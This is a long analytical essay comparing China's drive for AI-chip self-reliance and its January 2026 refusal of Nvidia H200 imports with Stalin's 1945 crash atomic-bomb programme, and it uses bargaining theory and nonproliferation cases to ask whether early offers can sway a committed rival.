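# China's drive for AI and chip self-reliance compared with the Soviet decision to build the atomic bomb

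## The question and the background it needs

China's drive for self-reliance in artificial intelligence (AI) and advanced computer chips is a long-running state effort to make both without inputs that a foreign government can cut off. The Chinese government set a goal in 2014 of having a world-leading chip industry by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Washington did not broadly restrict chip sales to China until 2022. The Soviet atomic bomb project is an older case of a state pursuing a technology in which the United States led. People who study AI policy often look to nuclear history for guidance, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Comparing the two cases bears on whether there is any point in approaching a rival early to talk when it has already decided to acquire a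 dangerous technology.

The Soviet decision came on 20 August 1945, when Stalin signed a decree that gave a special committee wide powers to build an atomic bomb. The United States had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki on 6 and 9 August. Officials in Washington had not yet decided whether to offer the Soviet Union a share in controlling atomic energy. Many historians doubt that any offer would have stopped the project.

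In January 2026, the Trump administration approved exports to China of the H200, then the second most powerful AI chip from the American firm Nvidia. That same week, Chinese customs told its agents not to let the chip in, and officials told technology companies not to buy it unless they had to, according to *China blocks Nvidia’s H200 AI chips despite US export approval* (2026), a Reuters report in Business Day. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had argued that such sales would weaken Chinese firms' incentive to catch up with Nvidia. The Chinese officials gave no explanation, and Reuters could not establish whether Beijing wanted to protect its own chipmakers, was undecided, or was looking for leverage in trade talks. The refusal alone is therefore weak evidence of how firm China's commitment to self-reliance is.

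### Talking early, and the objection to it

The argument for early engagement is that the country leading in a technology should approach its rival while the technology is young. At that stage, neither side has built its armed forces or industries around it, and the leader still has something to offer. Once the rival has its own version, both sides have more to give up. The physicist Niels Bohr appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt about the bomb before anyone had tested one, and Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, later proposed sharing control of it with Moscow and London. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and the political scientist Graham Allison applied the argument to AI. They pointed out that nuclear arms control took decades, and they thought AI was moving too fast for that. They argued that restraints would have to come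 before governments built AI into their security systems, so they urged Presidents Biden and Xi to meet about it within weeks.

The objection is that a rival already determined to build the technology has nothing to discuss. Kissinger and Allison supply the objection's main historical premise when they write that no great power has ever given up a new technology that it feared a competitor might use against its survival. They use this point to argue against proposals to pause AI development or hand it to a world authority. They still want talks, because Washington and Moscow managed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere while each was trying to outbuild the other.

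A state with a fixed intention to build a capability has an obvious reason to refuse talks about limits, meaning talks about forgoing, capping, slowing or sharing control of that capability. It is much less clear that this reason applies to risk-specific talks, which deal with accidents, misuse, testing or warnings of an incident and leave each side free to keep building.

### What a bomb needs

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission. A neutron splits a heavy nucleus, the split releases energy and more neutrons, and those neutrons split other nuclei. Very few materials can keep this going fast enough to explode. Physicists call them fissile, and the two that matter in practice are uranium-235 and plutonium-239.

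Neither is easy to get. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves the same way in chemical reactions, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate the two. An enrichment plant has to use their difference in mass, which is little more than one per cent, so it must repeat the separation many times. American engineers did this during the war with porous barriers and enormous magnets; centrifuges later replaced these methods. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. A reactor makes it when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and a separate plant then has to extract it from spent fuel so radioactive that workers must handle it from behind thick shielding.

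The bottleneck was therefore industrial. The Nagasaki bomb held only about six kilograms of plutonium, but the United States had to build reactors and chemical works on a huge site to produce it. Spies took some designs out of the country, and Hatz cites work by the philosopher Toby Ord on how Soviet espionage defeated the American project's secrecy. Stolen designs saved time, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build the plants.

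### What an AI model needs

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) compares advanced AI models' need for advanced chips to a nuclear bomb's need for enriched uranium or plutonium. Klyman and Piliero see few other important similarities, but this physical dependence explains why governments fight over chips.

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that turns a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. Training sets the weights. Computers feed the model vast amounts of text, compare its predictions with the actual next words, and repeatedly adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, this takes many thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Running the finished model to answer a request is called inference. A single answer takes a tiny fraction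 of the computing that training took, but a popular service answers millions of people, so its computing costs add up.

Both jobs use AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's H200 and Huawei's Ascend 910C, which are chips that do a great many multiplications at once. An accelerator's processor has to wait if data arrives more slowly than it can calculate, so stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) chips sit right beside it to supply data quickly. Training also needs fast links between accelerators, because thousands of them have to keep exchanging results.

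Nvidia's models for China show that a chip can be weak in one of these features and strong in another. After Washington restricted the company's A100 and H100 chips in 2022, Nvidia made versions with slower links between chips, the A800 and H800, and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. When Washington restricted those too, Nvidia released the H20. According to the Congressional Research Service, the H20 had less calculating power but good memory, which suited it to inference. The H200 has roughly six times the H20's performance, and Business Day describes it as far more efficient than the Ascend 910C for training large models.

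Nvidia and Huawei design advanced chips, but much of the production is done by foundries, companies whose factories (or "fabs") make chips to other firms' designs. The leading foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, and China's largest is SMIC. Engineers sort manufacturing processes into generations, or nodes, named seven, five and three nanometres, for example. These names no longer correspond to the size of any particular part of the chip, but a smaller number generally means more transistors in the same area and less electricity for each calculation. A fab using an older process can still produce accelerators, but its customers will need more of them, and more power, to do the same work.

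How far a fab can advance depends heavily on lithography, the step that prints the circuit pattern. A machine shines light through or off a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. The older deep-ultraviolet machines for advanced chips use light of 193 nanometres, while extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of EUV machines, and the Dutch government does not let it sell them to China. According to *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, that should in principle keep Chinese firms from making chips at the two- and three-nanometre generations. But a fab can get finer patterns from older machines by printing one layer in several passes. This takes extra steps and usually produces more faulty chips, so the lack of EUV raises costs and reduces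 volume as well as limiting the most advanced process a fab can reach.

### How American export controls work

The agency in charge is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. It keeps a list of goods, software and technology, and decides which destinations require a licence and how to judge applications. A "presumption of denial" means an exporter should expect a refusal, while case-by-case review leaves the outcome open. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved the H200 and comparable chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Sellers still needed licences, and the press release (BIS, 2026) listed independent testing in the United States and checks by the Chinese buyer on its own customers as conditions.

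BIS can also restrict individual companies by putting them on its Entity List, which includes Huawei and SMIC. A supplier then needs a licence to sell them items that other Chinese firms may be free to buy. This leaves a gap, because a listing covers only the companies it names. The Congressional Research Service reports experts' claims that Huawei had its Ascend chips made at Chinese fabs that BIS knew of but had not listed.

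Under its foreign direct product rules, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. Advanced fabs around the world use American tools, so the rules can apply to many advanced chips made outside the United States. In 2020 BIS used the rules to extend US controls to foreign companies that made chips for Huawei.

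Since October 2022, US export controls on China have covered chips and the machines that make them, because a country that cannot buy an accelerator may make one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) spells out this reasoning and adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment to the controls. The bureau justified the rule partly by pointing to China's wish for an "independent and controllable" chip industry. American officials were therefore treating self-reliance as a reason for controls while critics were warning that the controls would encourage it.

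For years, Chinese companies could get around these restrictions without shipping anything to China, by renting accelerators in someone else's data centre abroad and using them over the internet, which lawyers call remote access. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis named ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud businesses on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, an early 2025 discussion of American chip rules. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

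BIS moved against the practice in November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives companies with headquarters or parents in China more than 12 million units of computing power. The units measure "total processing performance", a score based on how many calculations a chip can do per second and at what numerical precision. The threshold equals 758 H200s, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). That is small for frontier training. Data centres that were already providing such access have 90 days to obtain a licence (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). By its terms, the new rule does not cover machines inside the United States, because they have not been exported.

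### Who acts on the Chinese side

"Beijing" is shorthand for several bodies. The leadership of the Communist Party, under Xi Jinping, sets national aims. Government ministries turn them into plans, permits and instructions to companies. The National Development and Reform Commission handles economic planning and major investment, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the chip and electronics industries, and Customs controls what crosses the border. Reuters asked all three agencies about the January refusal but had no reply by publication, and its report does not identify who made the decision.

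Huawei, a telecommunications company, designs the Ascend accelerators and sells them as an alternative to Nvidia's. SMIC makes chips for Chinese designers and needs foreign equipment to do it. DeepSeek develops AI models, as do Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which are much larger businesses with shopping, messaging and video services (ByteDance created TikTok) that need computing power every day.

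These companies do not all gain from the same policy. Keeping Nvidia out gives Huawei customers it might otherwise have lost, and more orders for Chinese designs mean more work for SMIC, but internet companies are worse off if they have to use weaker chips. Business Day reported that Chinese firms had ordered more than two million H200s before officials told them to hold back. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026), another Reuters report, states that later in 2026 officials were said to be offering a compromise in which Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should favour Chinese chips for inference. The companies still wanted American hardware. By October, AsiaOne adds, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia product that American rules still allowed,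 at a total list price of over $35 billion.

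## What it means to be committed whatever the other side offers

A state is unconditionally committed to acquiring a capability if no offer the other side could realistically make would change its decision. In principle, an analyst could test for this by working out what every realistic offer would be worth to the state and comparing the best one with the value of building the capability. If building is worth more, the commitment is unconditional.

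Whether a state is unconditionally committed depends on which offers count. If every imaginable offer counts, no state is, because some absurdly generous offer would always be enough. If only the offers actually made count, any state that refused them all is unconditionally committed, even if a slightly better offer would have changed its mind. The sensible choice is to count the offers that the rival has the means to make, could get through its own legislature and could carry out. This excludes a treaty that the Senate would vote down, because an American president could not deliver it. Commitment therefore depends partly on what the rival can offer. With the same determination, Moscow or Beijing could be unconditionally committed if Washington had little to give, but only conditionally committed if it had more.

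The definition covers only offers. A threat or a change of government may still reverse a decision that no offer would.

### Wanting it, making it at home, hurrying, and being first

Four other wishes can pass for unconditional commitment, and a determined government may have all of them at once. They do come apart, though.

In the 1960s India wanted a nuclear explosive, or at least the option of one, but was not in much of a hurry. China had tested a bomb in 1964, two years after the two countries fought a war, so India could not be first in the region. *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan 1996) describes what followed as a long bureaucratic fight. Prime Minister Shastri opposed an arsenal, partly because of its cost, and agreed only to a secret project that would let scientists set off an explosion within six months of a political decision. A later head of the Atomic Energy Commission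 stopped the project. India finally tested in 1974 without first making itself independent of foreign suppliers, and it was unprepared when Canada immediately ended its nuclear assistance.

Swedish planners cared a great deal about independence. American export rules made it hard to import uranium for a programme that might produce weapons, so the planners chose heavy-water reactors, which can run on the natural uranium Sweden had in the ground. Yet Swedish governments declined for years to decide whether to have a bomb, according to *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019). Similarly, a government may be set on making its own computer chips and still be undecided about how advanced they need to be.

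South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, reportedly told his scientists to build bombs by 1977, according to Burr's collection of declassified documents, *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976*. His officials tried to meet that deadline by buying equipment abroad, including a French plant for extracting plutonium. Haste made the programme less independent, because a country in a hurry buys what it cannot yet make. Park suspended the programme in December 1976.

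Wanting to be first is a different motive, because it depends on what the rival is doing. President Kennedy told the head of NASA in 1962 that he was not that interested in space and wanted to reach the Moon before the Soviet Union. The following year he proposed at the United Nations that the two countries go together. A government that mainly wants to beat its rival may lose interest if the rival drops out, while one that wants the capability for itself will carry on.

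### Joint control, supply and advance information

Under an offer of joint control, a state gives up building its own weapon and gets a share in managing the technology through a common body. This is more demanding than other offers and requires more trust, because the state gives something up now and gets the benefits later. A security guarantee has the same difficulty, because a state that stays without the weapon has to judge whether its ally would really keep a promise to defend it.

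A supply offer lets a country buy the technology from the leader. The buyer may not have to renounce anything, but it may stop bothering to make its own. The United States made Sweden such an offer at the end of the 1950s, when it cut the price of enriched uranium for buyers who promised not to use it for weapons. It was also harder to get weapons material from the spent fuel of the light-water reactors that used this uranium. Jonter explains that Sweden decided heavy-water reactors were too expensive for civilian power when the alternative was so cheap. The price cut thus had some of the effect of a weapons agreement, though Sweden didn't have to decide anything about weapons at the time.

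When the leader shares advance information, it tells the other side something it would otherwise learn late or not at all, such as that a weapon exists or that a test is coming. The other side can go on building exactly as before.

A government that refuses one of these offers may still accept the others, because the reasons for refusing differ. One that expects its rival to cheat has good reason to turn down joint control, but it can still buy a machine, since a delivered machine is harder to take back than a promise. Another might refuse to buy because it wants to protect its own manufacturers or fears the seller will later cut it off, yet be quite willing to discuss common rules. Neither has much reason to turn away a warning about a test. China's refusal of the H200 is evidence about its attitude to foreign supply, but it doesn't show how Beijing would respond to an offer of joint control,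 which nobody was making.

Accepting an offer is also an uncertain sign of a state's commitment, because it may buy foreign chips to keep its companies going while it builds its own factories.

### When a refusal shows distrust

An invented example makes it easier to see how a state can refuse a deal that it would like to have. Suppose a state values having a weapon at 100, expects a 90 per cent chance of success if it tries, and would have to spend 30 on the attempt. Building is worth 0.9 × 100 − 30 = 60. Its rival then offers joint control. The state would gain 80 if the rival kept its word and lose 50 if the rival broke it, because by then the state would have shut down its own programme. Let p be the chance that the rival keeps its word. The offer is worth

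80p − 50(1 − p) = 130p − 50.

At p = 0.4 this comes to 2, and the state refuses. At p = 0.9 it comes to 67, and the state accepts. The two options are equally good when 130p = 110, or p is about 0.85. The state wants the weapon just as much in every case. An outsider who saw only the refusal at 0.4 might wrongly conclude that the state would build the weapon whatever anyone offered.

Some states would refuse at any level of trust. If joint control were worth only 55 even with the promise kept, a state would always choose to build, which is worth 60. An outside observer couldn't tell its refusal from the distrustful state's. The table gives the break-even level of trust when one thing in the example changes.

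| Change to the example | Building is worth | Trust needed to accept (p) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0.85 |
| A broken promise costs 20, not 50 | 60 | 0.80 |
| Building costs 50, not 30 | 40 | 0.69 |
| The state has already spent 20 of the 30 | 80 | 1.00 |
| The state has already spent all 30 | 90 | No level is enough |
| Joint control is worth 55 if honoured, not 80 | 60 | No level is enough |

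A broken promise might do less harm if the state could keep its plants on standby while it watched how the rival behaved. Past spending matters more for the argument over early engagement. The state can't recover that money whatever it does next, so the remaining cost of building falls as the project goes on. A state that would have accepted a believable offer at the start may refuse the same offer near the end, even if its aims haven't changed. That favours approaching a rival early, provided the rival would believe the offer then.

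A state can meet the definition of unconditional commitment only because it distrusts its rival. If the rival has no way of raising p to 0.85, no realistic offer is acceptable. A better method of inspection could change that, but it would not sway a state that prefers building even to a promise it fully believes.

The theory behind this comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), in which Fearon asks why rational governments ever fight, given that war destroys things both of them value. In his example, two players are dividing $100, and each can instead pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning it all. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less $20), so any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both. More generally, let A's chance of winning be w and the costs of war to A and B be a and b, measured as shares of the prize. Any peaceful division that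 gives A a share between w − a and w + b is then better than war for both. Fearon criticizes scholars for too readily assuming a deadlock in which no such deal exists.

If a deal does exist, something must stop rational governments from reaching it, and he finds two explanations convincing. One is that leaders have private information about their own strength and determination, and have reason to exaggerate both to get better terms. A government's declaration that it will build the weapon no matter what is therefore weak evidence of commitment, because a government hoping for a better offer would say the same thing.

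The other explanation is a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a deal but at least one would later have a reason to break it. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on a truce. Repeating the game does not help, since the loser may not survive to the next round. A state considering giving up its weapons programme faces a similar problem. Once it has closed its plants, the leading state is relatively stronger and can demand more, and no court will enforce the original bargain. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that disputes over things that seem impossible to divide are also commitment problems. On his view, the fact that a country either has the bomb or doesn't would not be enough to explain why two sides cannot reach a deal.

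Fearon's result about war applies only partly to weapons. In his model, two sides divide a prize that both want, and fighting destroys part of its value. A government may want a bomb for reasons that have little to do with its rival, such as prestige at home, and in that case there may be no offer it would accept. Fearon also assumes that leaders dislike gambling over the outcome and that they can divide the stakes or make up the difference with payments. A government can therefore be committed whatever its rival offers, but a refusal alone does not show that it is.

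### What the builder wants the weapon for

Whether a foreign offer can persuade a state not to build nuclear weapons depends on why the state wants them. Sagan sets out three explanations. On the security explanation, a state builds because it faces a military threat it cannot meet in any other way, so a believable guarantee from an ally could take the weapon's place. On the domestic explanation, laboratories, parts of the armed forces and politicians push for the programme because they gain from it. Foreign offers then have less effect, unless they give those people something else to do. On the norms explanation, leaders want the bomb because they see it as a mark of a modern or great power. A guarantee does little to give them that status, and depending on an ally might even detract from it.

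Sagan thinks French leaders built the bomb more to restore their country's standing than because they had stopped trusting American protection, which is the usual explanation. That loss of trust is linked especially to France's humiliation at Suez in 1956, but he points out that the government began secret weapons research in December 1954 and approved money for a prototype in May 1955. West Germany, Italy and others also faced a similar Soviet threat and did not build the bomb. If he is right, a stronger American guarantee probably would not have persuaded France to stop.

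*Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* (Farago, 2025) compares several cases and argues against treating security as secondary, because security concerns themselves shape domestic politics and norms. This is a fair objection, since laboratories get money more easily when they can point to an enemy. The three explanations can also be true of different people in the same government, so an offer might win over some of them and leave the rest as determined as before.

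### States that stopped

South Korea's case suggests that deciding to build a bomb does not settle whether a state will go through with it. Park Chung Hee had a serious motive, because the Nixon administration had decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops in South Korea and he feared that Washington would abandon him. He authorised a weapons programme in late 1974, according to a CIA report examined in *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011). When the Americans demanded in September 1975 that Seoul cancel the French plutonium plant, the acting foreign minister refused. The following month South Korea's ambassador argued that the plant was too small to matter. An American official replied that a year's uninterrupted operation could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three Nagasaki-type bombs. Burr's documents show that the ambassador admitted this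 was a devastating point and that Seoul might have to cancel.

Park ended the talks with France in January 1976 and suspended the whole weapons programme that December. Washington had threatened both the alliance and its support for South Korea's nuclear power stations. It had also reassured him by revising the American war plan to take the offensive and by sending warships and bombers in a show of force after North Korean soldiers killed two Americans in August 1976. Hayes and Moon give this reassurance most of the credit, but they also report the CIA's view that the weapons team's poor results made it easier for him to stop.

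Separating the promise from the threat matters for the definition, but it is difficult. Gerzhoy, in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues from West Germany's pursuit of the bomb between 1954 and 1969 that a guarantee may not be enough unless the protector also threatens to withdraw it. Miller (2016), reviewing the argument, explains that a threatened ally can never fully trust its protector, so it will keep some interest in a bomb of its own. In the example above, a promise alone may never get p high enough, and the protector then has to make building less attractive. Park's reversal shows that a package of offers and threats could move him, but not that an offer alone would have. Washington could withdraw its protection from Seoul, but a government has no such protection to withdraw from a rival.

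Sweden's reversal owed much less to threats. Its defence researchers had aimed at 100 tactical weapons, and by 1968 the country could have produced a bomb within a few years, according to Jonter's *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (2010). But Prime Minister Tage Erlander's party was divided, and he kept putting off a decision. Public support for a Swedish bomb fell from 40 per cent in 1957 to 17 per cent in 1965. The army and navy worried that the air force would get most of the money. Swedish commanders also came to believe that the American nuclear umbrella covered them. The United States had put in writing in 1960 that it intended to help, though Jonter finds no evidence that it told the Swedish government. Sweden gave up the option in 1968 by signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The weakness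 of the Swedish case is that the country never decided to build a bomb, so there was no decision for an offer to reverse.

South Africa had gone much further and built six weapons. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in 1993 that the threat had ended with the Cold War and the fighting in Angola. Sagan doubts that this fully explains why South Africa gave them up, because de Klerk had asked for a report on dismantling them in September 1989, before the Berlin Wall fell. Officials later burned the programme's records, which suggests to Sagan that they feared the weapons would pass to an African National Congress government. A change in domestic politics may have ended a commitment that foreign offers could not end. But none of these countries was a great power, so their cases are not evidence for or against Kissinger and Allison's claim about great powers.

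### Four tests and their weaknesses

Nobody can observe every possible offer or what a leader thinks each is worth. Four kinds of evidence can still help in both the Soviet and Chinese cases.

If a government made its decision before it received any offer, a bad offer cannot have caused it. The same reasoning applies to denials and threats. De Klerk blamed the arrival of Cuban troops in Angola in 1975 for South Africa's programme, but South African scientists had begun research in 1971 and secretly tested a scale model in May 1974. However, an early decision shows only what a government chose when it had no offer to consider. Park authorised his programme before the Americans put their demands to him, and he still suspended it. The date can also be hard to establish. Bergenäs, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, notes that Swedish research on defending against nuclear weapons overlapped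 with research on making them, so it is hard to say when the weapons work stopped.

Continuing a programme despite high costs is also some evidence of commitment. The evidence is strongest early on, when stopping would save most of the money. Later, a government may continue because finishing has become cheap. Leaders can also be misinformed about the cost. The head of India's Atomic Energy Commission claimed that 50 bombs would cost less than $21 million, a figure that left out the reactors and the separation plants. A government can also spend heavily and still stop, as Sweden did after two decades.

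A government that turns down every substitute for a weapon may want the weapon itself rather than what it is supposed to provide, or it may think the substitutes are worthless. After China's nuclear test, Indian officials rejected bilateral guarantees as incompatible with non-alignment and publicly doubted that any guarantee would be credible. An observer in 1965 who took these refusals as a sign of commitment might have expected India to rush to build a bomb, but India did not test a nuclear device until 1974. The French case adds another difficulty, because a government that wants prestige can refuse a substitute that provides only security.

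The most direct evidence is whether conduct changes when the terms change. Getting it requires a real change in terms and enough time to watch what follows. *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons* (Han, 2020) records that the country's weapons programme stopped in December 1976, but its missile work had permission to start again by September 1977, and a new government did not close the institutes involved until 1982. An observer in early 1977 could easily have mistaken a pause for a full reversal. An observer could also mistake a conditional refusal for an unconditional one. In the invented example, raising the state's trust from 0.4 to 0.8 increases the value of joint control from 2 to 54, but the state still refuses because building is worth 60.

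## Stalin's crash programme and the American offers

In September 1942 Stalin approved a small research project on the bomb, and in August 1945 he turned it into a crash programme, with first claim on money, people and materials so that it would finish as early as possible. Officials in Washington and London spent much of the same period discussing whether to share information or control with him, but they proposed very little of this to him.

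### The wartime laboratory

Soviet physicists were thinking about a bomb before spies told them about one. Between 1939 and 1941, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton worked out the conditions for a nuclear chain reaction. They calculated that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of fissile material, in a paper that went unpublished because of the war. David Holloway, the Stanford historian who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, describes this work in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) and thinks Soviet physicists could have made progress without espionage, though more slowly. Most of their research stopped when Germany invaded in June 1941.

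That October a Soviet agent in London passed Moscow the MAUD report, in which a committee of British physicists concluded that a bomb could be made with 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium. The report persuaded Churchill to go ahead, but nobody in Moscow acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentii Beria, who ran the police and intelligence services, suspected that information this good was a trap.

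In 1942 reports of German work on a bomb reached Stalin, and the physicist Georgii Flerov wrote urging him to restart Soviet research. Flerov had noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics and correctly guessed that the Americans had a secret project. A 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books leaves open whether the letter made any difference. On 28 September 1942, during the Battle of Stalingrad, Stalin ordered a project to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible.

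Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who took charge, doubted this was a sensible use of people in wartime. But when officials showed him the MAUD report late in 1942, he told them a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought. He also wrote requests for technical information from abroad, according to a paper from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington.

The most useful answers came from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos. He reported that plutonium atoms often split spontaneously, which Kurchatov's team could not have measured because it had no plutonium. This spontaneous splitting meant that a plutonium bomb needed implosion, in which explosives around the core squeeze it inwards very fast. In June 1945 Fuchs supplied a detailed description of the bomb.

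The Soviet project was still tiny in early 1945, when Holloway estimates that it involved roughly a thousand people, or fewer. In May, Kurchatov and Beria asked for another 400 people for Kurchatov's laboratory, including support staff. If the Americans had made an offer then, Stalin would have had no reactors or enrichment plants to close.

### From Potsdam to Hiroshima

At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force. Witnesses disagree about Stalin's reply. Truman remembered him saying he hoped the Americans would use it against Japan, the British foreign secretary heard him say thank you, and Stalin's interpreter saw only a nod. Stalin already knew about the American project. Soviet agents had reported that a test would take place on 10 July, a few days before the actual date, with an expected yield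 of five kilotons.

The Interim Committee, which advised Truman on the bomb, had recommended telling Stalin much more. According to Holloway, it wanted Truman to say that both countries were working on the bomb and needed to discuss how to handle it after the war. Truman said nothing about control. Three Soviet officials who were at Potsdam later wrote that Stalin had spoken afterwards of speeding up the Soviet project. Holloway points out, however, that Stalin did not change his plans for attacking Japan until after Hiroshima, when he brought the attack forward by 48 hours in case Japan surrendered before he could claim the territory his allies had promised him.

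On 8 August, two days after Hiroshima, the American ambassador, Averell Harriman, called on Stalin. The Open University's *How did the USSR react to the bombing of Hiroshima?* reproduces the American record of the meeting. Stalin told Harriman that Soviet scientists had also tried to make a bomb but had not succeeded. Harriman said it would be a great thing if the Allies could keep the invention and apply it to peaceful purposes. Stalin agreed, and added that the secret would have to be well kept. When Stalin remarked that the work had been very expensive, Harriman told him it had cost over two billion dollars.

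Neither man proposed talks about controlling the bomb. Stalin also did not mention that Kurchatov was still working on a Soviet bomb, helped by a description of the American one.

Holloway believes Stalin saw Hiroshima as a move against the Soviet Union. In American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, he explains that Soviet leaders thought Japan was already beaten. They concluded that Truman had used the bomb to deny them gains in the Far East and to make them more willing to compromise on the settlement in Europe. Stalin responded by being more difficult, because he expected any concession to bring demands for another.

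Stalin did not expect an American attack soon, and he was sending soldiers home. He thought the immediate danger was that Washington would use its monopoly on the bomb to dictate terms. He also expected another world war in twenty or thirty years, after Germany and Japan had recovered. These concerns limited what an American offer could do for him. A promise not to attack would have addressed a danger he considered remote, but it would not have reduced American bargaining power, which would last as long as the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not.

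### The decree of 20 August 1945

The decree's thirteen clauses appear in English in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (1945). They cover who would be in charge and what those people could take. None sets a date for finishing a bomb or deals with international control.

In clause 1 Stalin created a Special Committee of nine under the State Defence Committee, the small wartime cabinet he headed. Beria chaired it. Its members included Georgii Malenkov, who represented the top leadership, and Nikolai Voznesensky, who ran Gosplan, the state planning agency. Only Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa were scientists. Clause 2 gave the committee authority over all work on atomic energy, from research and prospecting to the "development and production of an atomic bomb". Clause 3 added a Technical Council of eleven, mostly scientists, to examine research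 plans and plant designs.

Clause 4 established the First Main Directorate to run the factories, and in clause 10 Stalin released Boris Vannikov from his post as munitions minister to lead it. Holloway compares the job to managing the Soviet equivalents of Hanford and Oak Ridge, the main American sites for making plutonium and enriching uranium. Under clauses 5 and 6 the Special Committee drew up the work plan, gave binding orders to other departments and took anything needing a government decision straight to Stalin.

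The financial clauses come closest to the definition of a crash programme. Clause 7 let the Special Committee decide how much money, labour and material the Directorate needed, and required Gosplan to enter those amounts in the plan as "special expenditures". Clause 8 set up an office inside Gosplan to help, under a deputy chairman whom Stalin relieved of his other duties. Clause 9 routed construction money through the State Bank and excused the Directorate's institutes and factories from registering their staff with the financial authorities. Clause 11 barred outside organisations from interfering with the work, or even asking for information about it, without special permission. Clause 12 gave the Special Committee ten days to recommend which existing institutes and factories the Directorate should take over.

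Two of the clauses reached beyond Soviet borders. Clause 2 covered uranium deposits in "Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, and other countries" as well as at home. Stalin wanted the bomb quickly and was fairly willing to use someone else's design. In clause 13 he told Beria to organise foreign intelligence work on the uranium industry and atomic bombs, and put him in charge of all the spy services' work in the field.

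The decree is good evidence that the bomb had become a priority, but it does not show whether Stalin would have given it up for something else. A leader can dissolve a committee, and Park Chung Hee suspended a South Korean weapons programme that he had authorised.

### People, money and uranium

Stalin confirmed the priority in person on 25 January 1946, when he met Kurchatov for about an hour with Beria and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. *Notes on the discussion between I.V. Kurchatov* (Kurchatov, 1946) records Stalin telling him that small-scale work was a waste of time and that he should proceed "on a Russian scale", without looking for cheap methods, and build something crude quickly instead of polishing it. Stalin also wanted to use German people, equipment and factories as fully as possible. Although the country had just lost 26 or 27 million people, he promised that several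 thousand scientists could live very well, with their own cars and country houses.

More than 600,000 people worked on the project in 1951, according to official figures Holloway cited to the Nuclear Museum. About 200,000 were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly East Germany, and over 100,000 were prospecting or mining in the Soviet Union. More than 200,000 worked in construction, and about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory, enrichment plants and plutonium works. Some of the workers were prisoners, who mined uranium in Central Asia and constructed the building for the plutonium reactor near Chelyabinsk, in the Urals.

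Holloway gives no total cost, and the decree's special budget category would make one hard to work out. The two billion dollars that Harriman mentioned was the American cost, which is a poor guide to Soviet spending because Kurchatov's project used stolen information and forced labour.

Half the programme's workforce was looking for uranium or mining it, because in August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where its supply would come from. Central Asia had some undeveloped deposits, and the Czechoslovak mine at Jáchymov would not produce much. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, tried to keep the Soviet Union short of uranium. American forces removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that was due to come under Soviet occupation, and Groves had bombers hit the plant that had made uranium metal for the German project. In December 1945 he claimed that the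 United States controlled 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium.

Groves's efforts may have delayed the Soviet Union. Khariton and a colleague found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov estimated that this alone saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. But in 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the Erzgebirge, in the Soviet zone of Germany. Uranium turned out to be much less rare than Groves believed, and Soviet geologists found more when they searched for it.

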